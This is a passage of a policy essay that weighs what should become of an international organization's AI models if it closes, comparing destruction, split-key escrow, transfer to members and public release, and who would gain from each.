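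The draft treaty gives the organization ownership of the models but does not specify who would get them if the organization closed. Releasing the weights or passing intellectual property to a company would be a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes. The list of major decisions does not include destroying the models or transferring them to a member government. Read literally, the draft would let the United States use its majority to give itself the models, unless a court treated the transfer as a release of the weights.

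Past organizations mostly left behind buildings, archives, money and debts, which the members could divide or hand to a successor. AI models are harder because a member can give up its official copy and secretly keep another. The engineers would also remember which methods had worked. Hospitals and government offices might depend on the service. The founders would have to choose among several outcomes, each giving power to different parties.

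| Option | Who could use the models afterwards | Who would gain most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destruction | Nobody, unless someone kept a copy | Whoever could rebuild them soonest |
| Escrow | Nobody, until enough key holders agree | The key holders, if they act together |
| Transfer to one member | That member | That member |
| Transfer to all members | Every member, separately | Members with the most computing power |
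| Public release | Anyone with enough chips | Large companies and countries with many chips, though excluded countries would gain access too |

Splitting the key would make the model easier to destroy. If four of the nine founders deleted their shares, the other five could not recover the key, and every encrypted copy, wherever stored, would become useless. Founders could not prove that they had deleted their shares, but if all nine promised to do so, at least six would have to break their promise and cooperate to recover the key. Deleting the shares would not affect an unencrypted copy made while the model was running.

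Destruction would also leave the engineers' knowledge intact, so a second attempt would be quicker and cheaper than the first. The United States would be well placed to make one, with half of the data centres and probably the contractor on its soil. If the limits on outside training ended with the charter, the United States could start immediately.

A custodian would store the encrypted weights in escrow while the founders kept their shares of the key. Courts could then examine the models if people claimed compensation for past harm, and a successor organization could resume the work. But six founders could also reopen the models with no charter to restrain them. Giving some shares to non-members or judges would prevent the founders from doing this alone.

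Giving every member a copy would be less fair than it looks, because the United States could run far more copies than New Zealand. Each government could also retrain its copy to be loyal to that government. A thief would need to defeat only the weakest of nine security systems, and after a successful theft the model could become public.

A public release would break the members' monopoly, but nobody could reverse it. It would also conflict with the draft's definition of "safe", which requires that the models cannot help rogue actors develop or use new biological weapons. People could train away a released model's refusals and run it where no inspector could see it.

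The service's users complicate every option, because someone has to run the models while hospitals find a replacement, and that operator would have a readable copy of them. The founders could reduce this problem by giving members weaker models that are good enough for hospitals and tax offices, putting the most capable ones in escrow for a fixed period, and then deleting the shares of the key. They would need to write this into the charter before AGI exists.
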